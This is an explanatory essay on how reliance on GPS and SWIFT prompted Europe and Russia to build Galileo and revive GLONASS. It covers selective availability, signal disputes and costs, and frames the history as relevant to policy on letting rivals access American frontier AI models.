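# How dependence on foreign satellite navigation and payment systems led states to build their own, and what this implies for offering rivals access to AI

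## How GPS and SWIFT work, and how access to them can be withheld

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a satellite navigation system. Its satellites send timed radio signals that let a receiver compute its position and the time. The United States government owns GPS, and anyone may use the civilian signal for free. SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. Transport and telecommunications in most countries came to depend on GPS, and cross-border banking on SWIFT. Governments outside the United States have long worried about a cut-off, in which the state or firm that controls a service withdraws or degrades it.

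Some states responded with a sovereign alternative, a system that a state builds or controls so that it can do without the foreign one. In navigation, Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou, and Russia revived GLONASS, a Soviet military system. In payments, Russia set up SPFS and China set up CIPS. Other states also worried about losing access but built less.

Some states' decisions to build their own navigation and payment systems bear on a current question of AI policy. American companies develop many of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and Washington has to decide how far a rival such as China may use them. Access might lead the rival to rely on American models and delay its own programme, or it might speed that programme up if the rival comes to fear losing access. The answer depends partly on how precisely a supplier can withhold a service, and GPS and SWIFT differ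 greatly in this.

### How a receiver finds its position

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time the signal left. The receiver subtracts that time from the time of arrival and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite (National Research Council, *The Global Positioning System*, 1995). A signal that took 0.07 seconds has travelled about 21,000 kilometres.

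One such distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. Three spheres meet at two points, and one of these is normally far from the Earth's surface, so three satellites would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. Ordinary receivers have cheap clocks. Light covers 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a clock that is wrong by that much makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown and needs a fourth satellite. For each satellite *i* it solves:

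measured range = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

Here x, y and z are the receiver's coordinates, xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ are the satellite's, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. Four satellites give four equations for x, y, z and b. The US government's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Signal Specification* (1995) also defines a position solution as three coordinates and a time offset.

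Solving for b also gives the user a very accurate clock. Gleason (2009), *Galileo*, a US Air Force officer's doctoral dissertation on the European programme, describes how telephone networks and other systems came to synchronise themselves by GPS time. A cut-off would therefore also hurt organisations that don't use GPS for navigation. The dissertation cites an American commission that warned in 2001 that losing this timing could disable emergency services' communications, disrupt banking and interrupt electricity distribution.

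GPS receivers pick up signals from the satellites but transmit nothing back, so the operator has no list of users. This also lets the satellites serve what the Department of Defense, in its *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Standard* (2020), calls an unlimited number of users.

The Department of Defense approximates the accuracy of a GPS position as the ranging error multiplied by the dilution of precision. The ranging error is the typical error in the distance to one satellite. Dilution of precision is a factor for satellite geometry, and it is smaller when the satellites in view are well spread across the sky. When they are close together, their spheres cross at shallow angles, and a small error in distance moves the crossing point a long way. The approximation holds when the errors are similar for all satellites and average out to zero.

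### Selective availability

GPS carries a coarse code that is open to everyone and a precise code that the US military encrypts. The designers expected the coarse code to be accurate to about 100 metres and the precise one to about 10. According to the National Research Council, tests on the first satellites showed a much smaller difference. In the late 1970s, a Joint Chiefs of Staff report recommended limiting civilian accuracy to between 300 and 500 metres. The Pentagon first set the limit at 500 metres, then announced in 1983 that it would change this to 100. On 25 March 1990 it began enforcing the limit by activating selective availability, which deliberately degraded the civilian signal.

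The method combined deliberate variations in the satellites' clocks, called "dither", with false orbital data, called "epsilon". Dither made the measured range in the equation above wrong, and epsilon made xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ wrong. A receiver with the right encryption keys could remove both errors. Only the US armed forces, their allies and a small number of other users authorised by the US government held these keys.

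The Pentagon could change the size of the error on orders from the National Command Authority (the President and the Secretary of Defense). It set the error to zero in September 1990, according to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a set of government briefing notes, and restored it on 1 July 1991. It had removed the error because the army was short of military receivers and many American troops in the Gulf War carried civilian ones. Operators could not vary the error by region, according to the US government's page *Selective Availability*, so removing it for American troops also gave Iraq full accuracy.

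Civilian users had meanwhile found a way around the degradation, called differential GPS. A reference station at a precisely surveyed point compares the distance it measures to each satellite with the distance it should measure, and broadcasts the difference as a correction. Nearby receivers have almost the same errors and can subtract them. Selective availability made this workaround harder but didn't prevent it. Because the deliberate error kept changing, stations had to update their corrections more often. The National Research Council calculated that, for a permitted error of 0.2 metres, a station had to send a new correction about every 10 seconds with selective availability on, and every 22 minutes with it off. The US Coast Guard was building a differential network for shipping and the Federal Aviation Administration was building one for aircraft, both to remove an error that another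 part of the government had introduced.

Defense officials still defended the policy, arguing that an enemy was more likely to use the plain civilian signal than to go to the extra work of differential correction, and that US forces could find and destroy or jam a correction station in wartime. The National Research Council disagreed. It argued that an enemy able to operate GPS-guided weapons could also operate a differential station, and could make a local one hard to detect. Russia's GLONASS also already broadcast an undegraded signal of similar quality. And because a weapon that lands within 100 metres of its target can do serious damage, the military would need to jam the signal in a war whatever accuracy it had allowed beforehand.

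The council recommended setting the error to zero immediately and deactivating the feature after three years. One reason, a diplomatic one, was that this could "potentially forestall the development of rival satellite navigation systems". The council offered no evidence about any particular state to support this forecast of how dependent states would react to better access.

### The error before and after

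The National Research Council published a typical error budget for a civilian receiver. Every row except the last two gives the error in the measured distance to a single satellite, in metres, at one standard deviation.

| Source of error | With selective availability | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Selective availability | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Ionosphere (charged upper atmosphere) | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Troposphere (lower atmosphere) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
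| Satellite clock and orbit data | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Receiver noise | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reflected signals | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Combined ranging error | 25.3 | 8.1 |
| Geometry factor (horizontal) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Horizontal error, about 95% of the time | 101.2 | 32.5 |

The individual errors are independent, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. Multiplying the combined error by the geometry factor gives the typical horizontal error, and doubling that gives a radius that contains about 95% of positions. With selective availability on, the combined error is 25.3 metres and the geometry factor is 2.0, so the radius is 2 × 2.0 × 25.3, or 101.2 metres.

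The deliberate error accounted for about nine tenths of the squared total, so reducing any other error improved accuracy little while it lasted. Removing the ionospheric error completely would have cut the total error only from 101 metres to about 97. With selective availability off, the same improvement cuts the total from 32.5 metres to about 17.

Officials often said the error would fall from 100 metres to 20. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal used those numbers when the government announced its plans in 1996, and *Selective Availability* gives the later accuracy as 10 to 20 metres or better. With the same geometry, 20 metres corresponds to a ranging error of 5 metres, so the difference from the 32.5 in the table depends on how cautiously one estimates the errors from the atmosphere and the receiver. Measured errors were smaller than either figure. At a station in Erlanger, Kentucky,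 95% of positions fell within 45.0 metres on the last day of degradation and within 6.3 metres two days later, according to the government page *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. The station's receiver used two frequencies, which corrects for the ionosphere, so an ordinary user in 2000 would not have done quite as well.

### The decision to stop, and what remained possible

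In March 1996, President Clinton approved a policy that promised to end selective availability, the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, within four to ten years, with a yearly review from 2000. The White House's fact sheet, *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), describes GPS as a primarily military system that was fast becoming part of the world's information infrastructure. Clinton acted at the first opportunity, announcing in his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) that the degradation would end at midnight on 1 May. Existing receivers improved within minutes, without modification. In 2007 the government said that it would buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without selective availability.

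Clinton's reasons were partly commercial, since the government wanted the world to adopt American navigation technology, but the military reason matters more for dependence. In his statement, Clinton cited threat assessments that found minimal risk to national security, and said the United States had demonstrated that it could deny GPS signals region by region. The government was giving up a crude way of restricting GPS after acquiring a better one. European governments noticed this and continued with Galileo.

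Denying GPS to a region mostly means jamming it. Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a transmitter in the area can drown them out on the civilian frequency. US forces can keep using the encrypted military code, which is also broadcast on a second frequency. In 1995, however, most military receivers had to lock on to the civilian code before they could find the encrypted one, so jamming the civilian signal also hampered American troops. The National Research Council urged the Pentagon to buy receivers that could acquire the military code directly, and judged that the technology already existed.

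American assurances to civilian users have not ruled this out. In the 1995 signal specification, the United States promised 48 hours' notice of any planned disruption, but only in peacetime. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, the board that then oversaw GPS stated that the United States could prevent hostile use without disrupting civilian uses "outside the theater of operations", but gave no such assurance for civilians inside it. American law requires the Secretary of Defense to provide the civilian service worldwide, continuously and without direct charge, but Congress can change that law without the consent of foreign users.

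Washington also kept control of the restricted signals, which are encrypted and reserved for armed forces or authorised government users. They remain available mainly to the US military and its allies. They are no longer much more accurate than civilian signals. The Department of Defense reported that, with the signals of 2018, good civilian receivers were accurate to within 3 metres horizontally 95% of the time. The encryption still provides resistance to jamming and to spoofing, the transmission of false signals that imitate the real ones. Access requires keys, and the United States can decide country by country who receives them. An ally whose weapons rely on the restricted signals is therefore more exposed to an American decision than a civilian using a phone.

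### One payment from Nairobi to Hanoi

Payments between countries involve two separate activities. In financial messaging, banks send each other standardised payment instructions. Settlement is the transfer of funds between banks' accounts. SWIFT handles only the messaging, which moves no money by itself.

Suppose that an importer in Nairobi owes a manufacturer in Hanoi 50,000 US dollars, and that the two companies' banks have no accounts with each other. Leaving fees aside, the payment might go as follows:

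1. The importer instructs its bank in Nairobi to pay. The bank deducts the equivalent of 50,000 dollars from the importer's account.
2. The Nairobi bank keeps dollars at a bank in New York, which is its correspondent bank: a bank that holds accounts for foreign banks and makes payments for them. It sends the New York bank a SWIFT message with the amount, the manufacturer's name and account, and the name of the bank in Hanoi.
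3. The New York bank deducts 50,000 dollars from the Nairobi bank's account and passes the sum to a second New York bank, where the Hanoi bank keeps its own dollars. It can use Fedwire, a system in which the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, debits one bank's account and credits the other's.
4. The second New York bank credits the Hanoi bank's account and informs it by SWIFT message.
5. The Hanoi bank credits the manufacturer.

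SWIFT carried the messages in steps 2 and 4. The money moved only as entries in the books of the five institutions that held accounts, and the dollars never left the United States. If both foreign banks had used the same correspondent, that bank could have settled the whole payment in its own ledger.

There are therefore two ways to stop this payment. First, SWIFT can refuse to carry the Nairobi bank's messages. The bank would still have its dollars in New York, but it would have to send its instructions another way, such as by telex or a different network, which is slower and more prone to error and fraud. Second, the US government can order the New York banks to freeze or close the account. In that case, neither SWIFT nor any replacement for it would help, as long as the payment is in dollars.

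### Who owns SWIFT and whose law binds it

SWIFT is a cooperative company under Belgian law, with its headquarters at La Hulpe, near Brussels. It belongs to financial institutions that use the service, rather than to any government, and these shareholders elect its board. It connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight of SWIFT, working with the central banks of large economies, including the Federal Reserve.

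SWIFT is a Belgian company and must obey European Union regulations, which the EU used to make it disconnect certain Iranian banks in 2012 and certain Russian banks in 2022. The United States has no comparable authority over SWIFT, but it has several means of pressure. One of SWIFT's data centres is on American soil, within reach of American subpoenas, and its largest users need dollars. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) models how powerful states use such dependence, and one of its examples is the American pressure on SWIFT to monitor the transactions of suspected terrorists. The paper also describes how American secondary sanctions make foreign firms choose between complying and giving up business with the United States and its network.

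Clayton and his co-authors treat the dominant payment system as one that the United States controls in practice. This is a fair description of dollar settlement, but to withhold access to SWIFT, Washington must either win European agreement or make threats convincing enough that it doesn't need that agreement. A government that fears disconnection from SWIFT therefore has to consider its relations with both Brussels and Washington, whereas access to GPS depends on Washington alone.

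### Denying a region and disconnecting a bank

GPS is a free broadcast, so the United States can hardly deny it to a single user. When it degraded the civilian signal, it did so for the whole world. Jamming can be confined to a region, but it requires transmitters within range and disrupts the civilian frequency for friend and enemy alike, and governments are unlikely to use it short of armed conflict. The United States can control access user by user only on the restricted signals.

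Each bank connected to SWIFT has its own identifying code, and SWIFT has to recognise both sender and recipient before it can deliver a message. It can therefore disconnect one bank while leaving others connected. Because it can do this without force and reverse it later, the threat is much easier to carry out in peacetime, over a dispute that nobody would go to war about. A company whose bank has been disconnected may still be able to pay through another bank that has access.

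The two services also differ in what it takes to replace them. A new messaging network is of little use for foreign payments until foreign banks agree to join, and each bank wants to be on the network that other banks already use. Clayton and colleagues show that this preference makes a single global system efficient and leaves anyone excluded from it with poor substitutes. In their model, the cost of losing a service depends on how much a country spends on that type of service, the dominant supplier's share of that spending, and how easily users can switch. On this measure, they find that financial services are the main source of American economic power, though they stress that both the trade data and the ease of switching are very uncertain. Navigation has much weaker network effects. A receiver computes its position equally well however many others are in use, so a country that launches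 a full constellation can rely on it even if no other country does.

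## Galileo: Europe builds a system independent of an ally

The European Union built Galileo to be independent of GPS, although most EU members were NATO allies of the United States and the EU was not preparing for a war with it. Galileo therefore helps show how much the risk of being cut off matters to governments that think it unlikely, and what other reasons they have for paying for their own system.

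### The case of February 1999

The European Commission, the EU's executive, first sought a share in a joint system. In 1998 Neil Kinnock, the transport commissioner, said Europe would greatly prefer to cooperate, but only on the right terms. According to the CORDIS news notice *Commission outlines strategy for European role in GNSS development*, he wanted Europe to have a full part in developing and running the system, guarantees of adequate control over the signals, and equal terms for its firms.

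A year later the Commission recommended a separate constellation in *Involving Europe in a New Generation of Satellite Navigation Services* (1999), the policy paper that gave Galileo its name. The Commission saw "serious problems of both sovereignty and security" if safety-critical navigation lay outside European control. It also feared that a foreign operator with a near-monopoly could change the service or start charging for it, and that Europe would then be unable to develop an alternative quickly. It expected European firms to have trouble competing in a world market it thought would reach €40 billion by 2005.

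The missing guarantees concerned ordinary reliability as much as deliberate denial. International conventions require EU states to provide safe navigation. A regulator would struggle to certify a landing system that relies on GPS if the operator promises civilians no particular level of service and accepts no liability for failures. The Commission also complained of unpredictable temporary gaps in GPS coverage, some over the European mainland. It wanted Galileo to offer, alongside its free signal, a paid one with guaranteed performance and insurance cover for users if the system fell short.

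The chapter on what was at stake for Europe is about 1,000 words long, and a reader who judged only by the number of words on each topic would conclude that Galileo was an industrial project. About half the chapter concerns markets, the space industry and jobs. About a fifth covers strategic matters, and a third of that is about the political ties that a joint project might strengthen. Another fifth covers transport, with only a sentence or two on the lack of guarantees.

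The length of each argument is a poor guide to how much it mattered to the Commission, though, because a market forecast needs figures that a claim about sovereignty doesn't. Even in an annex on economic benefits, the Commission described some of the main benefits as political, notably control over safety-critical services. Its dealings with the United States are better evidence of its priorities.

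### What Washington offered

American and European officials held three rounds of talks in 1998. The Americans ruled out joint ownership of the basic GPS constellation and a full European role in controlling it, mainly for military reasons. They wanted Europe to accept the civilian GPS signal as the basis for all civilian use. In return, they would consider letting Europeans help modernise GPS and manage its civil functions. They would also consider a statement of intent to keep the signal free of direct charges, end selective availability and give notice before any planned withdrawal.

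This package addressed nearly every complaint in the Commission's paper except the lack of control. It was also weaker than it looked, because a statement of intent isn't binding and the White House had already promised in 1996 to end selective availability within ten years. The Commission rejected what it called the "zero option" of relying on other people's satellites. It was much more receptive to Russia's offer of joint ownership and management of a civilian system developed from GLONASS. In 1999 the Commission was thus willing to share a system with a former adversary that offered joint control, but not to rely on an ally that didn't offer it.

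### After selective availability

In May 2000 the United States ended selective availability, its deliberate degrading of the civilian GPS signal, which removed ordinary users' most obvious complaint. This should have weakened support for Galileo if poor accuracy had been driving the project, but the Commission had never relied much on that complaint. Its 1999 paper mentions selective availability only once, in the list of things that Washington might give up.

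In its next policy paper on Galileo, in November 2000, the Commission made a new complaint, that the Americans had improved the signal from one day to the next. The Commission found it unacceptable that European receiver manufacturers and their customers should have to adapt without warning to decisions taken elsewhere.

The rest of the Commission's argument was largely about guarantees. Banks, telephone networks and power grids were starting to take their time from navigation satellites, and the Commission thought that Europe could not entrust this to one or two foreign systems under military control. It also claimed that only Galileo could provide dependable position reports from ships, and cited the recent wrecks of the *Erika*, an oil tanker, and the *Ievoli Sun*, a chemical tanker. In a footnote it conceded that the other systems could do this too if they were certified and their operators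 guaranteed them. Better accuracy did not meet that condition. As CORDIS's *Galileo project set to continue* put it, anyone could buy a GPS receiver and find their position, but the receiver guaranteed neither accuracy nor continuity of service.

The Commission wrote that Washington had made its decision under pressure from users and in the light of Galileo's development. The UK Parliament, in a briefing note, also attributed the change "at least partly" to the plans for Galileo. Neither cited American evidence, and Clinton had made his promise in 1996, three years before the Galileo proposal. The claim is still plausible, because the Commission had been proposing a European role in satellite navigation since 1994 and Clinton acted at the earliest date his policy allowed. If it is right, the United States improved its offer partly because Europe might build a rival system, and Europe went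 ahead with Galileo anyway.

EU transport ministers did postpone a firm commitment in December 2000, but for other reasons. *The Politics of Galileo* (Lembke 2001), which draws on interviews with officials, attributes the delay to disagreements about funding, security and the legal form of the management. France, Italy and Spain regarded Galileo as a strategic public service and wanted to commit quickly. Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and Sweden wanted private firms to invest early, and opposed military use because they thought it would jeopardise business investment. By the spring of 2001, France had played down its interest in military uses and, with Italy and Spain, accepted a strictly civilian system. Germany had softened its demand for a dominant private role.

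On 12 March 2002, the Commission's transport department argued that the world must not depend on "the current monopoly of the American GPS system" and warned that high-tech industry would suffer without Galileo, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure* (2002). Later that month, the transport ministers approved development. In May, the EU set up the Galileo Joint Undertaking to manage the development phase until 2005, according to EUR-Lex's *Satellite navigation*.

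A 1995 report to the US Congress, quoted by Lembke, had argued that worldwide acceptance of GPS would slow the development of alternatives. It also expressed doubt that any single European nation, let alone the EU, could unite in opposition to GPS. Acceptance did spread. But the more European transport and industry relied on GPS, the more damage an interruption would do, and the Commission used this growing reliance as an argument for building Galileo.

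### The dispute over overlapping signals

Gleason writes that the United States initially opposed Galileo on economic, military and political grounds. Galileo would compete with GPS in profitable applications. It would also end American control over global navigation signals, which an enemy might then exploit, and a Europe with its own system might need NATO less.

In December 2001, as EU ministers prepared to decide on Galileo's development, US Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz wrote to the defence ministers of NATO allies to object to the system's planned frequencies. According to Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), the European Commission's transport department complained that the letter was "in danger of muddying the waters" and added that acceptable solutions were possible.

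The quarrel was about American plans to jam civilian signals in a war zone while keeping the encrypted military one. A new American military signal, the M-code, was designed to make this easier. The satellite multiplies the code by a 10.23-megahertz square wave, which moves most of the signal's power from the middle of the frequency band into two peaks, 10.23 megahertz above and below it. The band is centred on 1,575.42 megahertz, so the peaks lie at about 1,565 and 1,586 megahertz. A jammer aimed at the middle of the band, where the civilian signal has its power, leaves the M-code largely intact.

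Europe was planning an encrypted signal for government users, the Public Regulated Service. If this signal had shared the M-code's frequencies, American forces could not have jammed it without jamming themselves, which was an obvious attraction for a European government worried about American jamming. But an enemy with access to the signal would also have been safe from American jamming, and Washington would have had to ask the Europeans to switch it off. The United States would then have depended on its allies' decision, just as Europe depended on American decisions about GPS and wanted to stop doing so.

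By September 2002 the Commission said the talks had entered a "decisive phase", according to CORDIS's *Galileo project takes shape*. The two sides signed an agreement on 26 June 2004. Europe accepted an encrypted signal whose humps lie 15.345 megahertz from the middle of the band, where the main humps of the M-code fall to zero. It also accepted an open signal that keeps most of its power within a few megahertz of the middle. The United States agreed to broadcast a compatible civilian signal from its future satellites. Both sides agreed to broadcast the difference between their system clocks, so that receivers could combine the two systems more easily.

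American forces can therefore jam Galileo in a war zone and keep their own military signal. Europe gave up the protection that an overlap would have provided, but it didn't give Washington the power to turn Galileo off everywhere. The Commission considered this good enough, and in an October 2004 proposal it told EU governments that the conditions for deployment were met and asked them to make the decision irrevocable.

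Europe accepted that navigation signals might sometimes be withheld, but it wanted the power to withhold any signal it relied on to be its own. The Commission wrote in 1999 that it must be possible to deny Galileo to enemy forces in a war. Times Higher Education's *Commission proposes the future management structures for GALILEO* describes a 2003 plan for a security centre that could scramble or interrupt the signals in an emergency. The Commission hoped the centre would also help bring about the agreement with the United States.

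### How the cost grew

When Kinnock presented Galileo in 1999, he told reporters that a cost of less than €3 billion was "not unbearable", since 15 countries would share it over ten years, Flight International reported. The Commission's estimate for 1999 to 2008 was between €2.2 billion and €2.95 billion, a range that covered two designs. The larger design, with 36 satellites in medium orbit and nine in geostationary orbit, would cost €2.2 billion and meet European requirements on its own. The smaller, with 21 satellites in medium orbit and three in geostationary orbit, would cost €1.6 billion but would need GPS and local correction stations to meet those requirements. Security, certification and a restricted signal would add €600 million to €750 million. The satellites and ground stations for the independent design would therefore cost over a third more than those for the smaller one. The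 detailed budget in the annex was for the smaller design.

The Commission hoped that private investors would pay for much of this, but it wrote that it would be "illusory" to expect the private sector to develop and provide Galileo alone as long as the United States gave away its basic signal. One possible source of income was a levy of €20 on every receiver sold. If half of the 14 million new cars in Europe each year had receivers, the levy on those receivers would raise €140 million a year, paid by people who could otherwise use GPS for free.

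By the end of 2000 the estimated cost had risen to €3.25 billion, and the Commission wanted €1.5 billion of private money for deployment. Industry replied that governments would first have to bring Galileo level with GPS, Lembke reports. Negotiations with a consortium of eight companies continued until 2007. The companies failed to form the single firm that was supposed to run the programme, according to TechRadar's *EU alternative to GPS will be launched*. In May 2007 the Commission's *Galileo at a Cross-Road* (2007) called for a political choice about how to proceed. On 8 June EU ministers stopped the negotiations and recognised that the programme needed more public money, according to the Commission's *Progressing Galileo* (2007).

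Free access to GPS had made a private competitor very hard to finance, but governments could still pay for a system without expecting a return. Günter Verheugen, a vice-president of the Commission, said "we don't have an option of giving up". According to a European Parliament summary, the Commission now planned to deploy the whole constellation through public procurement, with full operation by the end of 2012, and to bring in private partners only to run it.

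Galileo missed that date too. Its first services began in December 2016, eight years later than the Commission had planned in 2000. In July 2019, faults in the ground equipment that computes the satellites' orbits and time interrupted the navigation service for most of a week. Few people noticed, because their receivers kept using GPS.

The EU's budget regulations allotted about €3.4 billion to satellite navigation for 2007–2013, €7 billion for 2014–2020 and €9 billion for 2021–2027, more than €19 billion in total. These sums cover both Galileo and EGNOS, a European service that broadcasts corrections to GPS, but exclude what Europe spent before 2007. They also pay for operations, replacements and a second generation of satellites, whereas the €3 billion of 1999 was for development and a first constellation, so comparing the two would be unfair. A fairer comparison is with a forecast from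 around 2000, reported by Lembke, that building and running Galileo would cost €7 billion up to 2020. The EU allotted about 50% more than that to the two programmes for 2007–2020.

As of 2026, Galileo provides a worldwide service, and Europe is still adding satellites. An Ariane 6 rocket launched two more on 17 December 2025, according to Hein's *Inside Galileo* (2026). Hein, a German engineer, took part in the negotiations with the United States and later worked on Galileo at the European Space Agency (ESA).

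### Security, prestige or industry

Sceptics have long suspected that Europe wanted Galileo for status and contracts and used security as a pretext. The Register (2007), a technology news site, interpreted the Commission as saying that major powers should have their own satellite navigation, just as they should have nuclear weapons. It also doubted the Commission's forecast of revenue from military users, because the United States already gave its NATO allies access to the encrypted GPS signal. Hein confirms that many European armed forces at first saw Galileo's Public Regulated Service as an expensive duplicate of what they already had.

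He is just as critical of the economic case. Governments and companies arrived in Brussels in 1999 and 2000 with "wish lists" of contracts and benefits, and the study meant to define the system's architecture became a channel for these competing demands. Hein thinks the economic forecasts owed more to political need than to analysis, and the 1999 figures support his view. The Commission put the benefits of Galileo to European industry and users at about €80 billion between 2005 and 2023. It assumed that Galileo would double European firms' market share compared with GPS alone, from 15% to 30% in 2005 and from 30% to 60% in 2023. The numbers came from research with industry, which stood to gain from the contracts, and ignored any business Galileo might take from other activities. Even so, Galileo was expected to increase use only slightly in some of the largest markets. Satellite navigation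 was forecast to reach 93% of cars by 2013 with Galileo, against 90% by 2016 without it.

Defenders of Galileo reply that NATO's access to military GPS did nothing for airlines, railways or banks. Gleason cites an estimate by the Netherlands Economic Institute that a two-day GPS failure would cost European transport alone €220 million. About 14 such failures would equal Galileo's 1999 price of €3 billion, so insurance against short outages could hardly justify the project by itself. Long or deliberate interruptions were a stronger argument, but nobody could estimate how likely those were. ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo* gives independence as the chief reason for the project, although it also compares the decision to build Galileo with the decisions to build the Ariane rocket and Airbus aircraft, both major projects of European industrial policy.

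Fear of a cut-off also drew on a misremembered event from the Gulf War of 1991. The United States had the power to degrade the GPS signal, but it suspended the degradation during the war. Hein mistakenly writes that it degraded GPS then.

Gleason proposes a way to tell the motives apart. If security came first, military organisations would be expected to pay for the system and make the decisions, whereas civil bodies and companies would do so if the motives were economic. If pride came first, there should be evidence that European identity and prestige overrode both security and economics. Galileo looks civilian by this test, since transport ministers approved it and transport and research budgets helped to fund it. But Gleason also asks whether governments called it civilian because they could not otherwise have agreed on it. Lembke's account supports this possibility, since France stopped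 emphasising military uses while trying to win over governments that opposed them.

The collapse of the partnership with industry in 2007 is better evidence of why governments wanted Galileo. Investors had shown that they did not expect to earn enough from it to justify the risks. If governments had wanted it mainly as a profitable business, they would probably have cancelled it then. They paid for it themselves instead, which suggests that they valued something other than revenue. Industrial policy may still have been a motive, because public procurement gave European space companies the same work with less risk.

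Hein singles out two motives as sound: breaking the American monopoly and joining the leaders in high technology. The record supports both, and probably neither would have been enough alone. The wish for control explains why Europe turned down the American offer of 1998 and still wanted its own system after GPS became more accurate in 2000. The prospect of markets and contracts helped win over governments such as Germany's, which saw no military need for the system. The risk of a cut-off was a good reason to want Galileo, even though most Europeans thought one unlikely, but getting the system built took an industrial coalition.

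### What Europe can now do without GPS

A receiver that uses only Galileo can compute its position and the time anywhere in the world. If the United States switched off or degraded GPS, European users with suitable equipment would still have satellite navigation, and European governments would still have an encrypted service. The EU controls access to the encrypted service, and Britain lost that access when it left the EU.

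Few users choose between the systems, because ordinary phones and car navigation units combine Galileo with GPS, and often with GLONASS and BeiDou. Having more satellites in view improves the geometry, which matters most in cities, where buildings block much of the sky. If a phone in a narrow street receives signals from only two GPS satellites and two Galileo ones, neither system alone can give its position, because each needs four. Together they provide four measurements, but the two systems keep slightly different time, so the phone has five unknowns: three coordinates, its own clock error and the offset between the systems. If the satellites broadcast this offset, as the 2004 agreement provides, only four unknowns remain and the phone can calculate its position.

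Receivers that use both GPS and Galileo also protect users if either system fails. They relied on GPS during the Galileo outage of 2019, and they would rely on Galileo if GPS failed. Older receivers that pick up only GPS lack this protection.

The armed forces have moved more slowly. Most European countries had agreements with the United States on military GPS long before Galileo existed. Hein notes that the EU has still not formally designated Galileo as a system for both civilian and military use, which he considers increasingly hard to justify given Europe's need to rebuild its defences. He adds that most member states' own navigation plans give the military the final say in a crisis, whatever the EU says about civilian control.

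Aviation, which did much to start the European programme, also still depends on GPS. Aircraft that use satellite guidance to approach a runway need a warning within seconds if a signal becomes unreliable. In Europe, EGNOS has provided this warning since well before Galileo's first services began. But EGNOS was designed to correct and monitor GPS signals, so it cannot replace them if the United States withdraws them.

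## GLONASS: a Soviet military system that Russia later revived

The Soviet leadership approved GLONASS in December 1976, more than a year before the first GPS satellite flew. No country depended on GPS yet, so fear of being cut off from it cannot explain why the Soviet Union started the system. That fear might explain why Russia rebuilt GLONASS after 2001, when GPS had spread around the world and most of the GLONASS satellites had failed.

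### A system for missiles

The Soviet navy already had a satellite navigation system, Tsiklon, which helped ballistic missile submarines find their position. It was accurate for stationary or slow-moving ships, but a receiver had to observe the satellites for several hours, which made it useless for guiding a new generation of missiles. In 1968 and 1969, institutes of the Defence Ministry, the navy and the Academy of Sciences began planning a single system for Soviet forces on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and they finished the requirements in 1970. The eventual design had 24 satellites at an altitude of about 19,100 kilometres, eight in each of three orbital planes.

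GLONASS was originally meant to provide accurate positioning for ballistic and cruise missiles, according to the journalist Vladimir Karnozov, writing in Flight International in 2002. The Jamestown Foundation's *Did GLONASS Failure Sink Ivanov's Chance at the Presidency* (2008) describes the first satellites as a Soviet move to counter the Pentagon's GPS. But when the first satellite went up on 12 October 1982, the Soviet news agency TASS announced a system for civil aircraft, transport ships and fishing boats. NPO PM (2007), the company that designed the satellites, also wrote that their purpose was to locate ships and aircraft. Civilian users did not get access until 1991, however, which fits the military explanation better. The Soviet Union had weapons similar to those of the United States and was not going to rely on an American signal to guide them.

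### From 24 satellites to seven

GLONASS declined quickly because its satellites were short-lived. The first model was guaranteed for three years, and at that rate Russia would have had to replace eight of its 24 satellites every year. They actually lasted 52.6 months on average, according to the Russian Aviation and Space Agency's *Status and Development of GLONASS* (2002), which reduces the number to five or six a year. A Proton rocket carried three at a time, so Russia needed about two launches a year to keep all 24 in service.

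Russia completed the GLONASS constellation in December 1995. In June 1996 it offered GLONASS free to international aviation, in an agreement with ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency. It then launched no more satellites until December 1998. In the six years to the end of 2001 it launched nine of the roughly 33 it needed. It could not afford the rest, because funding for the space programme had fallen by about 80% between 1989 and 1999.

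By June 2002 seven satellites were in use, with four in one orbital plane, three in another and none in the third. Karnozov reported that users could compute a position for 10 to 12 hours a day over Russia, but for as little as an hour and a half in some remote regions.

Russia looked for partners to share the cost. It offered Europe a joint civilian system, and the European Commission thought Russian know-how would speed up Galileo and that Europe could share Russia's radio frequencies. In 2000 Russia also began talks with China about using GLONASS jointly in return for help improving it, but the two governments could not agree on terms.

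### Why Russia rebuilt it

In August 2001 the Russian government approved a programme to restore GLONASS between 2002 and 2011, at a planned cost of 23.6 billion roubles, then about $760 million. In a 2002 presentation, the Russian Aviation and Space Agency listed the programme's main goals as social and economic development, state security, a continued leading role in satellite navigation, and success on the world market. The presentation did not mention dependence on GPS. According to Karnozov, the plan projected more than seven million GLONASS receivers by 2011, only 85,000 of them in state organisations. The government expected a profit of 16 billion roubles by 2015 if Russian firms could make competitive receivers.

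The presentation doesn't mention GPS, but that is weak evidence about motives. The agency wrote it in English, presumably for foreign colleagues, and had no reason to tell them about a military weakness.

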